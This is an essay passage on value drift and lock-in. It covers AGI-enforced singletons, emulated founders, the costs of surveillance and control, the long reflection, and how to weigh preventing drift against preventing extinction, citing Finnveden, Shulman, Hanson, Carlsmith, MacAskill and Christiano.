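To stop value drift, a singleton would have to last. Past rulers have been bad at lock-in, which means fixing a set of values or institutions for a very long time. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove the usual causes of failure. A world government would have no foreign enemies to conquer it, its digital officials wouldn't age, and an army of AIs that shared its goals wouldn't mutiny.

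It is unclear how much each of these causes has mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the problem of succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if nobody aged.

Lasting institutions also need to apply old values to new situations, and written rules are often too vague for this. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing, for example. With emulation, an institution could store a founder's mind and run a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up. It could brief several copies in different ways, in case the briefing swayed them, and have them discuss the answer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to conjuring the ghosts of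 Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution and treating their answers as final.

For everyday work, the institution could frequently reset its AIs to a version it had tested, or put important decisions to a vote among AIs with different experiences. If each of 11 AIs has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 1 in 3,400. But a vote is useless if the same argument persuades them all. A sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to let its AIs hear such arguments or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy altogether.

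Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lasting stability is feasible, but they don't predict that it will happen. They think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that gave up economic growth and new technology could avoid most of the events that change people's values. Holden Karnofsky is more cautious. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history.

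MacAskill defends a weaker claim in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes could have lasting effects on the course of the future. Part of his case is what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that can secure itself for a few decades can use that time to find ways of lasting for centuries, and then use those centuries to find ways of lasting even longer. It therefore doesn't need to know how to last forever when it takes power.

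He also counts self-modification and the design of new beings as sources of stability, but a commenter on another of his pieces, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, thinks they would cause instability. Either could be true, depending on who controls the technology. In a free population, editing keeps producing new kinds of mind for selection to act on. A regime that controls all the editing can test each change and restore the old version if it dislikes the result. So the technology that speeds up drift could also be used to stop it, but mainly by someone who already has a great deal of power.

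### What the control would cost

Bostrom admits that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. With an army of AIs and no foreign rivals, such a regime might stay in power just by watching people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. A liberal singleton might need much the same surveillance, so the system would already be in place if a tyrant later took over.

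Carlsmith writes that stopping value drift would mean forbidding the creation of agents like his locusts, which want only to grow. It might also mean limiting reproduction, economic growth, new technology, military power and settlement in space. He compares this control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He isn't sure such control is possible, since selection acts on firms, ideas and institutions as well as on individual minds, and a government can't easily watch all of them. People who support control also tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get a totalitarian one, or a merely incompetent one that keeps out anyone with a better idea, as an old monopoly does.

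Hanson thinks stopping value drift would not be worth it, even under a well-meaning government. His *On Evolved Values* argues that stopping evolution, or even slowing it to a crawl, would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. The universe would keep changing, and he fears the civilisation would slowly rot, holding on to its old values while achieving less and less of what it could have achieved. This fits his view of competition between cultures, since a world government that adopted a disastrous rule would have no neighbours to learn from. Hanson also points out that stopping evolution would work only until we met aliens who hadn't stopped theirs.

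Bostrom would reply that a singleton doesn't have to stop everything. It could leave most people alone, allow experiments, and step in only when something threatened its constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes that people endorse, such as the results of votes or moral reflection. This would reduce the risk of rot considerably. But the faster emulations can copy themselves, the more closely even a minimal singleton would have to watch them. At one doubling a day, a single dangerous emulation would have about a billion copies after thirty days, so monthly inspections of computers would come too late.

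Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad competition would be. Suppose a good singleton would be worth 100, a tyranny 0, and unrestrained competition 40. Creating a singleton is then the better bet if the chance of getting a good one is above 40%. If the tyranny would be full of suffering and worth −50, the chance has to be above 60%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves agents like locusts, despite the dangers.

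### A long reflection

To avoid both unrestrained drift and premature lock-in, some philosophers propose a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, which suggests that the reflection might take tens of thousands of years. Toby Ord speaks of centuries or more, Dai of thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill of perhaps a million.

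Humanity would lose less from the delay than it might seem. A million years is only 0.01% of the time needed to travel ten billion light years at close to the speed of light. But this holds only if everybody waits. A group that left early could claim much of the territory the others were still discussing, so a long reflection would need something like a singleton to hold people back.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejects the proposal outright. Forbidding only irreversible changes is hard, because ordinary changes can add up to irreversible ones. The shift from farm life to city life, for instance, happened without anyone deciding on it, and reversing it now would be intolerably disruptive. An authority that wanted to keep every option open for ten thousand years would therefore have to interfere with much more than space travel. People used to such a world might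 also never agree to end it.

One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the dispute comes from a difference in values. On this account, Hanson would accept that a long reflection makes it more likely that we would like the future, but he isn't trying to bring about a future that is good by present standards. This explains some of his lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't address his worry about rot, which should trouble people who want to preserve present values at least as much as it troubles him.

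Reflection might also fail. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans aren't ready for very powerful technology because we have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad we are. Fixing this could take a long time and might not succeed. Meanwhile, values would keep drifting. If each generation lost a random 1% of the values it inherited, as in the earlier example, only about 2% of the original values would remain after ten thousand years. The people who finished the reflection would need some way to tell which changes in their values came from learning and which came from drift.

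A more modest approach is to avoid making permanent decisions early. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests keeping options open by preventing autocracy and making commitments explicitly temporary, among other ways. For example, countries could agree on rules for space that expire after thirty years unless everyone renews them. His idea of escape velocity shows the weakness of such agreements, since whoever gains power under temporary rules may use it to make them permanent. Still, an expiry date gives everyone else a clear time to object, and it requires much less control than a long reflection.

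### Preventing drift and preventing extinction

Any effort spent on preventing drift could go towards preventing extinction instead. In an online exchange about persuasive AI, Christiano said he thinks people have good reason to care how values change, partly because later generations may have no interest in reversing the changes. But given how uncertain we are about morality, he doesn't think preventing drift should count for much more than ensuring the survival of a population whose values have drifted. He would find it very hard to justify giving preventing drift ten times the weight.

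Suppose an ideal future is worth 1, a future with drifted values is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. Preventing drift gains 1 − v, while saving a drifted civilisation from extinction gains v. The two matter equally if v is one half. For preventing drift to matter ten times as much, v would have to be 1/11, or about 9% of the ideal future's worth.

Some people might accept a figure that low. MacAskill estimates that a future in which we survive would achieve 5% to 10% of the best possible value, which would make closing the gap 9 to 19 times as important as survival. However, his estimate covers every way the future could fall short, including a failure to work out what is good, so drift would account for only part of the gap.

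The choice also depends on how much people can reduce each risk. Christiano points out that even if preventing drift and preventing extinction matter equally, work on drift might achieve much more. If the same money could reduce the chance of drift by 3 percentage points or the chance of extinction by 1, spending it on drift would do three times as much good. He limits this to drift that we don't endorse, so anyone acting on this argument would first have to decide which changes those are.
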